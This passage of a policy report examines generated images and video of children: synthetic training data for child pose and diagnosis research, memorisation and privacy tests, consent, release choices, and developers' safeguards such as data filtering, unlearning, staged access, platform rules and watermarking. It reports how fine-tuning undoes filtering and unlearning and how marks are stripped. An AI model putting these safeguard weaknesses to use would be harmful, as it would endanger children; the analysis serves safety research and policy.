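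Satire is harder to judge. The day after Sora 2 came out, a user posted a mock toy advertisement about the crimes of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who abused girls. Futurism thought it had elements of cutting satire but was also plainly making fun of real child abuse. Both readings are fair, because the joke can be aimed at powerful men who escaped punishment, and a survivor who sees it may still feel that it makes light of her abuse.

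Moderators can ask whether a parody uses an identifiable child, sexualises any child or is likely to be mistaken for real footage, without having to judge how good the joke is. If none of these applies, the parody should stay up even if most people find it tasteless, but the platform needn't recommend it to thirteen-year-olds. Age limits and recommendation settings suit much of what Ekō found better than removal does, since a film about self-harm that helps a parent understand her son may be bad for him to watch alone.

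## Generated footage of children in research

A hospital that wants software to flag possible cerebral palsy in phone videos of three-month-old babies needs recordings of many babies, including some who were later diagnosed with the condition. Few such recordings exist, and parents have good reasons not to let a child's medical videos circulate. Generated footage seems to offer a way around this problem because no real baby has to be filmed.

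### Training software on invented children

Software trained on data from adults often works poorly on children, who have proportionally larger heads and shorter limbs. *Synthetic Child* (Zeng, 2026) addresses this problem in desktop devices that warn children when they slouch over their homework. Zeng posed a 3D computer model of a child's body in ten ways of sitting at a desk, which gave the exact position of every joint. An image generator then turned each pose into a photorealistic picture of a fictional child. Zeng used the resulting 11,900 images to retrain a network that finds joints in photographs.

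The network's average precision rose from 58.7 to 71.2 on about 300 real photographs of children. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how reliably the network places joints close to where human annotators marked them.

The photographs show only four children, so the gain might be quite different for another four. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using images of children. The original network had no special training on children or on views from a desk camera, and the generated images supplied both. Retraining the network on generated images of adults at desks would have separated the two effects.

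In an earlier project, *ChildDiffusion*, Farooq, Yao and Corcoran (2024) adapted an image generator to produce children's faces, arguing that the GDPR makes large collections of children's photographs hard to assemble. They openly released 2,500 of the pictures, sorted into five ethnic groups, and trained software to classify a child's ethnicity as a demonstration. No child had to pose for the training pictures, but anyone who uses such a classifier will use it on real children, who may object.

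Both projects made still pictures. Little of the research on infant movement or autism yet generates video of children, and most of it makes do with other material:

- *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* (2026), which concerns repetitive hand movements associated with autism, compares ten ways of stretching a small set of videos by altering existing clips.
- *Leveraging Synthetic Adult Datasets for Unsupervised Infant Pose Estimation* (2025) borrows generated adults to help software locate infants' joints.
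- *Computerized Assessment of Motor Imitation for Distinguishing Autism in Video (CAMI-2DNet)* (2025) transfers movements between virtual characters with different bodies, and combines this material with recordings of real participants.

Demand for generated video could grow quickly because researchers are already building tools that would use it. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (2026) describes one such tool, which works from short home videos.

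### Testing the privacy claim

*HERO* (2025), a paper on generating human reactions to videos, makes the strongest form of the privacy claim, arguing that generated footage doesn't violate anyone's right to their likeness because "none of the persons in the synthetic videos are real". This overlooks the people in the training data. Zeng collected no photographs of children for training, but attributes the realism of the generated pictures partly to the generator's "billion-scale training corpus", which very probably includes pictures of children.

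In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) object that existing face datasets may include minors and people who never consented. They offer instead 150,000 generated pictures of fictional people of all ages. But the model that generates the faces was trained on about 50,000 real ones from three existing datasets. To check for copying, the researchers measured the distance from each generated face to the nearest real one and averaged the results. A reassuring average can hide a few near-copies, which matter most for privacy.

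Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *FaceKit*, a toolkit for measuring facial signs of rare genetic diseases. It includes a generator trained on 4,559 photographs of patients, many of them children. To test whether faces from such a generator could be recognised as real patients, the researchers trained a second one on about four fifths of the photographs and held back the rest. The held-back photographs served as a benchmark because two patients with the same disease sometimes look alike by chance. The researchers set face-recognition software so that 1% of the held-back photographs counted as matching a patient in the training set. At that setting, only 0.13% to 0.17% of the generated faces matched one, depending on the software.

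The result for the pictures' overall look was less reassuring. With the benchmark set at 5%, 8.6% of the generated pictures counted as too similar to a training photograph. A generator may therefore copy other features of a particular photograph without copying the face, and a mother might recognise her son's picture from details that face-recognition software ignores.

Video models can copy movement as well as appearance. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four open text-to-video models using captions from the most duplicated clips in a public training set. Between 4% and 20% of the generated videos contained a frame that closely matched a training frame, and 19% to 33% repeated a training clip's motion. These rates come from older models and from captions chosen to provoke copying, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer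 matches. Some of the matching motion was harmless, such as a flag moving in the wind.

A child's way of walking can identify her even if her face has been replaced. One video model reproduced still pictures from a LAION dataset, so a child's photograph could reappear in a generated video even if the developer never trained the model on videos of children.

Researchers can screen generated scans for copies of real ones before sharing them. Dombrowski, Reynaud and Kainz (2024), in *Uncovering Hidden Subspaces in Video Diffusion Models Using Re-Identification*, generated ultrasound scans of the heart from training data that included two sets of children's scans. Their filter flagged between 0.3% and 7.3% of the generated images as too close to a real scan, depending on the dataset. They chose the cut-off arbitrarily, so the flagged images aren't proven copies, but a safer dataset is worth losing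 a few per cent of the images.

Generated data protects the children whom researchers would otherwise have photographed, but using it doesn't show that the generator used no pictures of real children or that it will never reproduce one. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a survey of synthetic face datasets and privacy, excluded datasets of children's faces as too specialised, so its findings for general datasets can't answer either question for children.

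### Could invented behaviour mislead a diagnosis?

A fictional child's posture label can be correct because Zeng set the joint positions before generating the picture and checked them afterwards. A diagnosis can't be checked this way, because nobody can examine a generated baby or find out how she develops. The label "healthy" therefore means only that somebody asked the generator for a healthy baby.

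Generated footage of babies could make software that assesses infant movement less reliable. *UDF-GMA* (2025), a paper on automating this assessment, explains that clinicians watch for spontaneous whole-body movements that vary in order, force and speed. About six to nine weeks after a baby's due date, these gradually give way to small "fidgety movements", which last until the baby is about six months old. Their absence is a warning sign of cerebral palsy. A generator could produce a baby who kicks convincingly but never fidgets. If engineers added that clip to the training set as an example of a healthy baby, a hospital's software could learn to classify babies without fidgety movements as healthy and falsely reassure their parents.

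Nobody seems to have measured this for generated video of infants, but there is relevant evidence from pictures of faces. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared how each disease changes facial measurements in real and generated pictures. In 18% of 1,013 comparisons, the generated pictures showed a change in the wrong direction, mostly where the real difference was slight. In one condition, Au-Kline syndrome, a moderate difference in the slant of the eyes almost disappeared. The generated faces were also least accurate for the diseases with the fewest patients, for which extra pictures would be most useful to doctors. The typical correlation between real and generated effects was 0.95 for diseases with 60 to 99 training patients, but 0.60 for those with 13 to 19.

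Generated data can also leave out much of the variety in real patients. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated that their video models had learned at most 30.8% of the training videos. They suggest this could explain why tools trained on synthetic scans perform worse than those trained on real ones.

A few bad training examples may be enough to make a network perform worse. Zeng's automatic checks and a brief manual review removed only about 100 of 12,000 pictures, yet the network scored 3.4 points lower without the automatic filtering. The automatic checks caught misplaced limbs, which software can measure, but a trained clinician would have to watch each clip to spot a missing fidgety movement.

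The hospital could still use generated footage of babies to train its software to locate arms and legs. It should use real recordings to train the software to tell healthy movement from worrying movement, and test the finished tool only on real children.

### Consent to research

Using real recordings of children raises the problem of consent again. Panchal, Khan and Katarya (2025) reused a public dataset of autistic children's walking and body movements in *Empirical Analysis of Nature-Inspired Algorithms for Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection*. They stated that the work needed no further ethical approval and that consent to participate was "not applicable". This is common practice for public data, and analysing movements to detect autism is probably close to what the families expected. Training a generator that can reproduce a child's way of walking would be a new purpose, so the argument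 about the school's photo form applies. Researchers planning to do this should ask the families for consent, or at least ask an ethics board whether the original consent covers it.

Creţu and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem when they tested whether removing children from training data prevents misuse. Part of the test required models that could reproduce the likeness of a particular child. They limited the possible harm in several ways:

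- They used as few pictures and children as they could: eight public images and three child celebrities.
- They did not name the children or publish any real or generated pictures of them.
- They labelled these images themselves, because they considered it unethical to send identifiable pictures of minors to outside workers without the children's consent.
- They undertook to delete the personalised models when the paper came out.

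These precautions deal well with what might happen after the experiment, but they don't address whether the children had agreed to take part. The pictures came from the children's own social media profiles, and at the time the researchers took public posting as a sign of consent. They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs, and concluded that ideally they would have asked a child and a parent directly.

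The researchers are right to have second thoughts, but stock photographs would have been only a modest improvement, because permission to use a child's picture in advertisements doesn't cover building a model that can generate new pictures of her. Asking families directly also has a drawback, because those who volunteer may not understand what such a model could do if it leaked. The researchers would have to explain this and let the child refuse.

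The paper reports ethics approval only for its user study, in which paid adults rated images. A board that reviews only how a study treats its raters may never consider the children in the photographs.

### What to release

Other researchers need enough material to check a result, but whatever they receive can also leak or be misused.

| Release choice | What others can check | Main remaining risk |
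|---|---|---|
| Publish results only | The reasoning, but not the data or the model | The researchers' own copies may leak |
| Share data under an agreement | The data, if they are approved | A recipient may pass it on |
| License code with limits | The method, by running it themselves | Some users will ignore the licence |
| Delete the model | Only what the researchers recorded before deletion | Someone may rebuild it from the data and code |

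Researchers can publish some of their materials and withhold others. Creţu and colleagues published their source code but withheld a set of images they had labelled as showing children, in case offenders found them useful. Zeng planned to release the generated pictures under a research licence that restricts the use of photorealistic images of children, and to keep the real test photographs private. Other researchers might get the joint positions from those photographs on request. These positions are enough to study the postures but not to repeat the test.

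*OMG-Avatar* (Ren, Liu and Hoi, 2026) presents software that turns one portrait into a moving 3D head. Its licence forbids making avatars of real people without their explicit consent, and the released code is meant to add a visible mark to everything it generates. The licence gives honest users a clear rule, but it isn't specific to children and has no rule on who may consent on a child's behalf.

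Releasing a generator calls for more caution than releasing a fixed set of pictures, because researchers can inspect every picture beforehand but can't inspect everything a generator might produce. If the generator can reproduce an identifiable child, the best default is to delete it after recording enough about its behaviour for others to judge the result.

### Questions for an ethics board

Before approving a project, the board should ask:

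- Could generated adults, virtual characters or existing recordings answer the research question?
- What did the generator learn from, and does its developer know whether that included children?
- If the project uses real children's pictures or movements, did the children and their parents agree to this use? What will happen to the model if one of them withdraws?
- Who will see and label the images?
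- If the tool will help diagnose children, who will check the generated behaviour, and how many real children will the researchers test it on?

Before the researchers release anything, it should ask:

- Have they compared the outputs with the training data, including movement, and reported the closest matches as well as the average?
- What could somebody who ignores the licence do with the material?
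- Would joint positions, or access for approved researchers, be enough to check the result?
- Who will delete the remaining models and images, by what date, and who will confirm it?
- Whom can a family contact if they recognise their child, and what can that person still withdraw?

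## Restricted release and safeguards inside the model

A company that releases a video generator must decide what to hand over, much as a research team does, but it may have millions of users and know almost nothing about them. It can intervene at six points, from choosing the training data to closing a user's account. Every copy of the model carries the effects of changes to its training data or to the model itself, but not the company's checks on how it is used.

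| Protection | In a closed service | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Limits what the model can produce | Survives, but further training can undo it |
| Suppressing a learned capability | Adds another barrier | Survives, but further training can weaken it |
| Testing before release | Finds faults the developer can still fix | Helps only if the developer acts before publishing |
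| Staged access | Lets the developer pause or go back | Ends on the day of publication |
| Checks on requests and outputs | Apply to every clip | Apply only if the person running the model wants them |
| Account action | Stops a known offender, at least under that name | Doesn't exist |

### Removing children from the training data

Since a model can combine children with adult sexual content, a developer can try to remove either one from the training data. Guidelines by the child-protection charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the guidelines. Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether removing children works, using image generators.

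The researchers first needed software to find the pictures of children. They compared more than 20 methods, some of which examined the picture, some the caption and some both. In a test set of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

A filter that finds 94% of the pictures of children in a dataset would still miss 6 million if the dataset contained 100 million of them. It would also remove many pictures that show no child. In the smaller of the two datasets that the researchers filtered, the filter removed 27% of all pictures, although only about 7% showed a child. At those rates, a dataset with 100 million pictures of children would contain about 1.4 billion pictures in total, and the filter would remove nearly 300 million that showed no child.

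A model can learn what children look like from far fewer than 6 million pictures. The researchers estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in their smaller dataset. The generator they trained on it could still produce recognisable children.

To measure how much filtering hindered misuse, the researchers needed a harmless stand-in for CSAM, which is illegal to make even for research. They chose a child wearing glasses, which raises no ethical concern and also combines a child with something that changes how the child looks. Human raters then judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

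The researchers measured difficulty by the number of requests a user would need. If each request succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n requests is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and they sought the smallest n that brings this to 95%. For the filtered models, n was 12 with the smaller dataset and 9 with the larger one. These values imply that between a fifth and a third of single requests succeeded. Almost anyone has the patience to send a dozen requests, so a filter that made a closed model secure would have to raise n until users gave up or the service noticed them.

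Filtering had one substantial effect: the children in the filtered models' pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. A closed service could build on that effect by also checking requests and suspending accounts. The researchers tested filtering only by itself, and they conclude that it gives closed models limited protection.

Researchers found that filtering training data gives open-weight models no protection against misuse. After some further training, a filtered model needed at most one more request than an unfiltered one to produce the content the filtering was meant to prevent. When the researchers adapted models to reproduce a particular child, filtering made no measurable difference, so it would not protect a girl whose portrait is on her school's website.

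Better detection software wouldn't solve this. The researchers imitated a perfect filter by picking a Pokémon character that first appeared after an existing model had finished training, so the model could not have seen it. They couldn't get the model to draw the character by describing it, but after further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

Filtering also made the models worse at innocent tasks. Besides the problems with playgrounds and young mothers, one filtered model more often drew women as if in a painting. The standard measure of picture quality mostly did not detect these changes. A less strict filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of them but caused others. For example, a model that had previously drawn playgrounds without difficulty produced fewer of them.

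These findings come from still pictures and from datasets far smaller than commercial ones. Glasses are also much simpler to add than anything in CSAM, so the exact number of requests means little outside the experiment. The researchers expect filtering to protect even less in larger datasets, because it would miss more pictures of children. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with video.

### Removing sexual content instead

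A developer can keep ordinary scenes of children, such as playgrounds, in its training data and remove the sexual material. The best evidence for this approach is in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compares three generations of one company's open-weight image generator. The company trained the first on loosely sorted web data that included sexual material. It filtered out adult content for the second, but users complained, and it appears to have let the material back in for the third.

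The researchers counted the adapted versions of each model generation that users had shared on a large website for such models, and how many of these the site marked as sexual. The figures for ordinary versions in this table are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

| Generation | Sexual versions | Ordinary versions (derived) | Sexual versions per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
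| Before filtering | 37,075 | about 76,000 | 49 |
| Filtered | 186 | about 930 | 20 |
| After the apparent reversal | 19,015 | about 28,000 | 69 |

The number of sexual versions fell by more than 99% with filtering, but the number of ordinary versions fell by almost as much because most people didn't adopt the filtered generation of the model. Some said this was because it couldn't produce sexual content, but others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The ratio in the last column is a fairer measure because it accounts for the model's unpopularity, and it still fell by more than half.

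This evidence is correlational. The company changed other parts of the model at the same time, and three releases from one company are too few to isolate the effect of filtering. The counts also cover sexual content in general, most of which presumably shows adults. Filtering probably still played some part, since the share of sexual versions fell when the company filtered and rose again when it apparently stopped.

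However, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is not enough. The company behind the open-weight video model that people now use most for sexual content reported that it had scored all its training data for such content and filtered it accordingly. It said this in one sentence, without details, and didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for more.

### Suppressing what a model has already learned

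Retraining a large model on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model's weights to stop it producing one kind of content while keeping its other abilities. Researchers designed most of these methods for still images, but Kamachee and colleagues point out that the same algorithms can work on video models.

Most current unlearning methods are fragile, but some newer ones hold up better. One from 2025 withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual content, where each step slightly adjusts the model's weights. The model could still learn from harmless pictures, which matters because people also adapt models for legitimate purposes.

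How good that protection is depends on who is trying to undo it. It might well stop a fourteen-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate and has never trained a model. Creţu and colleagues set a much higher standard for open-weight models, where undoing the protection should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Training an image generator of the kind they studied took tens of thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and 2,500 steps take far less.

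### Testing before release

Testers can learn a lot about a closed model by sending it requests and checking the output, because users will do the same. Much of the misuse of open-weight models comes from versions that somebody has trained further, so the developer also has to train the model further and test what it can then produce.

Kamachee and colleagues looked for such tests in the documentation for ten open-weight video models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times in the month before 8 October 2025. No developer reported any, though one described testing its original model for sexual content and CSAM, and another said by email that it had run some tests, without saying which. None reported using unlearning or a staged release. Five of the ten licences prohibited intimate imagery made without consent.

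Some of these developers may have done more than they published. The researchers read only English documents, and only one developer answered their questions. Publishing a safety test also invites criticism of the result, so even a careful company has a reason not to publish. But a parent, a regulator or a firm choosing a model can't rely on tests that developers haven't described.

Developers also have to test with stand-ins for CSAM, as Creţu and colleagues did. A model that fails on a stand-in is probably unsafe, but passing is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the stand-in may leave out something that matters to offenders, such as the position of a body.

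### Staged access

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches how they use it, and fixes what it can before letting in more people. OpenAI gave the original Sora to a handful of AI experts, artists and film-makers in 2024, according to *Sora*, a guide by eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator. OpenAI released Sora 2 to the public through a website and an app in September 2025. Its *Sora 2 System Card* said access would come later through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products.

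Google also released its video model Gemini Omni Flash in its own products first. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists Google's chatbot app and YouTube among the places where people could use the model, and says that performance results would follow when developers got access.

A company that first releases a model in its own app can see every request and change the rules quickly. But an app can reach far more people than an API, including teenagers, so this kind of staged release limits how people can use a model more than how many people use it. A few dozen testers also can't reveal everything that millions of users will try. Researchers soon obtained clips from Sora 2 that broke OpenAI's own rules.

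Developers of open-weight models can use the same stages before they publish. They might run a model as a closed service for six months, learn how people misuse it, suppress those capabilities and only then release the weights. The release is still irreversible, and the waiting period costs money. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staging is harder for academics and small firms, who may be unable to afford to run a public service.

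### Sora's rules

Sora checked uploads, requests, finished clips and accounts. Users could upload a photograph of family or friends and turn it into a video if they first declared that they had the right to upload it and that the people in it had consented. OpenAI restricted these videos more tightly than other Sora videos, and more tightly still if the photograph included a child or anyone who looked young.

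It was sensible to cover people who merely look young, because software can only estimate age from a face, and restricting a 20-year-old's holiday clip does much less harm than treating a 15-year-old as an adult. But OpenAI's description of the rules doesn't list what the tighter limits excluded. A school that wanted a pupil to say "Welcome to our school" would have had to try making the video to find out whether it was allowed.

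The declaration of consent was the weak point because it referred to the people in the picture without saying who could consent for a seven-year-old. The child's classmate could make the declaration as easily as her mother could.

Sora gave much more control to people who registered their own likeness through a feature called "characters". They could choose who used their face and voice, withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete every video that included them, even other people's drafts. This comes closer to revocable consent than any of the likeness laws do. But the feature would not have shown a child a video made from a portrait that someone else had uploaded, because she had not registered her likeness.

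OpenAI says it checked each written request, several frames of the resulting video and a transcript of the speech. Several frames are necessary because a clip can start harmlessly and become harmful later. A transcript can reveal a threat or a sexual remark, but not whether a boy really said that his classmate stole a phone, so a filter may not recognise the clips that hurt pupils most.

The protections for teenagers mostly concerned their own use of the app, which had a minimum age of 13. The app didn't recommend their profiles to adults, and adults couldn't start conversations with them. Parents could turn off private messages and choose a non-personalised feed. Teenagers also had a default limit on continuous scrolling, and their feed was meant to exclude unsuitable videos. These are reasonable rules for a social network, but they don't help a child who has never used the app and appears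 in somebody else's clip.

OpenAI's account of these rules is dated 23 March 2026. The next day, the company announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to a shortage of computing power, which Sora used heavily. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the API.

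The closure ended video-making in the app for all users on the same day, but it couldn't remove clips they had already downloaded. The app's rules ended with it, and anyone who still wanted to animate a child's photograph had to use a company with different rules.

Sora may return under another owner. In October, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was negotiating to transfer it to a start-up that makes tools for film-makers. The two companies had not settled the terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the weights. If it does, it will have to decide which of OpenAI's checks to rebuild, because most were part of the service, not the model.

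### Google and Adobe

Google's rules vary by product and by where the user lives. In its consumer app, users must have the rights to any picture they upload, and Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* says they can lose their account for violating other people's rights. That guide has no separate rule on pictures of children. Google's general policy forbids content that "sexualizes minors in any way", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2026).

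Google is stricter about avatars, which are digital doubles that people make from recordings of their own face and voice. According to AI Directory, Google told WIRED that only adults may make videos with their avatars. It would be odd if a sixteen-year-old couldn't animate her own recorded likeness while an adult with the rights to her photograph could upload it. A person can report to Google that someone has used her likeness without explicit consent, but she has to use a different form to get illegal material removed.

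Companies that build on Google's models face tighter limits. According to an older version of Google's cloud documentation, its Veo model rejects requests for videos of children unless the developer has chosen a setting that allows all ages and Google has approved the project. A reply to matstops in the Google developer forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation* says that current versions of Veo can generate only adults in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends Gemini Omni Flash over Veo for most purposes. Agentpedia's *Why Gemini Omni Flash refuses your clips*, citing Google's documentation, reports that developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can't upload or edit pictures containing minors with that model.

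A firm using either model couldn't animate the girl's portrait for the school's open day if the school were in Leeds, but if it were in Ohio, the firm could ask Google to approve a project using Veo. The girl has the same interest in how her likeness is used in both places, so the difference is hard to justify as child protection, though it may make sense as a way to manage legal risk.

Adobe's video service, Firefly, has a simpler rule. Most of the models it offers won't generate videos that show children or refer to childlike scenes, an Adobe community manager explained in a May 2026 reply to *Does not meet our guidelines* (Trevor.Dennis, 2026). The rule covers fictional children as well as real ones, so the cereal company couldn't use those models to generate its boy at breakfast.

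But Firefly also gives customers access to other companies' models, and a few of these allow depictions of children. The community manager recommended them to the customer. Adobe may have good reasons to let its partners set their own limits, but the restriction doesn't protect children much if customers can avoid it by choosing another model from the same menu.

These rules also stop people who have good reasons to animate photographs of children. In *Not sure why my images violate guidelines*, a discussion among Adobe's customers, a parent complained in Spanish that the service wouldn't animate a photograph of his son playing football in a park. In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a documentary company asked Google for an exception. It wanted to animate childhood photographs of women who are now mothers and grandmothers, so that their younger selves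 could appear in the interview chair. As adults, the women can consent for themselves, but the software detects only that the photographs show children.

In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, another applicant, Erkut_Melek, promised to obtain explicit parental consent, delete the original photographs within seven days and give the finished videos only to the parent. A forum user replied that requests involving children usually need a separate policy review.

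Such a review is probably the best available option, because somebody other than the uploader considers the purpose and the consent. It suits film companies much better than families. A father who wants a ten-second clip for his son's grandmother is unlikely to apply to a trust and safety team, and Google couldn't examine millions of requests by hand. For ordinary family pictures, a service could instead allow a narrow range of gentle movements and refuse new speech, changes of clothing and anything public. That would give the father in the park what he wants and leave little for a bully to use.

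### The case for open-weight models

Closed services can apply all of these rules, but they concentrate power in a few companies. Kamachee and colleagues criticize careless releases but accept that open-weight models spread that power more widely and help independent researchers.

Open models can also be better for privacy. A hospital that wants to blur or replace a child's face in a medical video can run an open-weight model on its own computer, while a closed service would require it to send the video to a company. Removing the abilities a model needs to generate abuse material also restricts lawful expression, because adults who want to make sexual content with consenting adults need a model with nearly the same abilities.

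A closed service has an operator who can fix it, although being closed doesn't make it safe, as Grok showed. In April 2022, OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 as a closed service, with filtered training data and checks on requests and outputs. Researchers later found flaws in those safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual pictures of particular individuals. Four months after its release, another company published a capable open-weight generator, and adapted versions of it became standard tools for making such pictures. Misuse of a closed service may be harder for outsiders to see, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

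### Is restriction futile once other models are public?

Anyone can already download video models with weak safeguards. Some people conclude that a developer that restricts its own model makes it worse for honest users without making children safer, because offenders will use another one.

This argument is partly right. When the image company filtered out adult content, many users stayed with the unfiltered version, which was still available. The filtered model was less useful for abuse, but the total amount of abuse may hardly have changed. Something similar happened in May 2025, when a large site for sharing adapted models banned those that reproduce real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and put them on another site, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

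Kamachee and colleagues reply that a barrier can reduce harm without stopping everyone. They compare it to online piracy, where studies found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined people could still find free copies. The comparison is imperfect because CSAM has no legal version that people could buy instead, but it suggests that many people give up when something becomes harder to find.

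The disagreement depends largely on which offenders each side has in mind. Kamachee and colleagues emphasise that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. Creţu and colleagues write about people who seek out CSAM, and warn that these offenders already break the law, use sophisticated tools and are likely to help one another. A small barrier could stop a teenage boy who has a classmate's photograph, but probably wouldn't stop an organised group. Stopping only such teenagers would still be worthwhile, because classmates are responsible for many of the deepfakes that target children.

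It also helps that a few models account for most of the misuse. Kamachee and colleagues counted mentions of each of the ten open-weight video models in online forums. Two of the models received 86% of the mentions in forums for sexual content, compared with 40% in general forums. On the model-sharing site, one model accounted for 94% of the sexual videos, but it also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so much of its dominance there comes from its popularity. Search results are also a rough measure, and the researchers had to assume that the models used for sexual content in general are also used for abuse.

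If misuse follows popularity, offenders will move to the next model that is clearly better, and its developer's only chance to make it safer is before publishing the weights. Existing models will stay available, but they won't improve much by themselves, and video from 2025 may look crude in a few years. Restricting new models therefore can't undo the present harm, but it can limit how realistic future abuse material becomes and how easy it is to make. This works only if most of the leading developers take part, since one careless release could weaken the effect of everyone else's restrictions.

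The proposal by Özcan and colleagues to tie openness to evidence of safety would fit video models reasonably well. A developer could publish weights once it had described how it filtered sexual content, tested the model after further training and reported the results. An independent laboratory could run the test for a university group that can't afford to. Children's pictures could mostly stay in the training data, so the model could still depict a playground.

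## Marking generated video and tracing its origin

A model that can still depict a playground will sometimes produce video that people mistake for real footage of children. Developers try to prevent this by marking their models' output with information about where it came from and whether AI made it. Suppose the school makes its welcome clip after the girl and her parents have agreed. On open day, a notice beside the screen can tell visitors that software made her appear to speak. If a stranger later reposts the clip and claims that she is missing, viewers have only the marks still on the file to show them that AI was used.

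### Four ways to mark or trace a clip

OpenAI combined four methods on Sora.

| Method | What it proves | Who can read it | Does it survive re-encoding, cropping and reposting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Very little, because anyone can draw one | Any viewer who knows what it means | Usually, but cropping can cut it off |
| Signed metadata | Who signed the file, and that the protected parts haven't changed since | Anyone with free checking software | Rarely |
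| Invisible watermark | That a particular developer's system very probably made or altered the footage | Whoever has the matching detector | Often, because developers design it to |
| Developer's record of outputs | That the clip closely matches one the developer's service produced | The developer, unless it lets others search | Usually, since the file itself needs no mark |

A visible label is a caption, icon or logo in the picture itself. Sora's logo moved around the frame, often with the creator's name. OpenAI promised that shared videos made from photographs of people, including children, would always carry a watermark. Visible marks can be removed, and even an intact one doesn't help viewers who don't recognise it. NewsGuard identified three Sora clips of police supposedly detaining protesters that drew millions of views in October 2025 with the logo still showing, and many users appeared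 to believe them. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that only Google's invisible mark would remain compulsory.

Signed metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard is Content Credentials, which companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC began developing in 2021. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describe its parts, which work together like this on a generated clip:

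1. The generator writes a set of statements, called a manifest. It can name the tool, give the date and state that AI made the clip.
2. Software computes a fingerprint of the file and adds it to the manifest, which ties the statements to that particular clip.
3. The company signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate shows that the key belongs to the company.
4. Anyone who receives the file can have software recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered a statement or a protected part of the file.

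Reporters made a Sora clip for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), and its manifest included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". A signature proves who vouched for such statements but doesn't prove that they are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, and that some of its advocates have overstated what it can do. If a school posted a correctly signed clip, a stranger could still put a false caption under it.

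An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to the picture or sound that people can't notice but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern runs through the footage, it can survive compression that wipes out metadata, although a determined person may still be able to remove it. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that only Google, Meta and Amazon were using such marks in September 2025. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that by May 2026 other developers, including OpenAI, were adopting Google's version, SynthID. Sora's clips also had an invisible mark, but at launch only OpenAI could use the detector, so a mother who found a clip of her daughter would have had to ask the company to check it.

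A record of outputs works even if a clip has lost every mark. The developer stores a fingerprint of each clip it delivers and compares any suspicious clip with the collection. The fingerprint has to stay nearly the same when somebody compresses or resizes the clip, unlike the one in a C2PA manifest, which changes if a single protected bit does. OpenAI says its internal image and audio search tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but gives no figure. If the developer also records which account made each clip, it can find out who made a deepfake of a girl when all her classmates deny it. But tracing an old Sora clip now depends on OpenAI maintaining its search tools after closing the app.

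OpenAI says all Sora videos carried signed metadata, but The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version for software developers added neither the metadata nor the logo.

### What platforms keep and show

Washington Post reporters posted their Sora clip on eight social platforms. All eight removed the signed metadata, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice. It labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which viewers see only if they click through to it. A copy downloaded from YouTube and posted elsewhere would carry neither the notice nor the metadata.

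Larger tests gave somewhat better results. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

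These results are worse for children than an average would suggest, because many thirteen-year-olds use TikTok and Instagram, which had the lowest scores, and few use LinkedIn, which scored higher.

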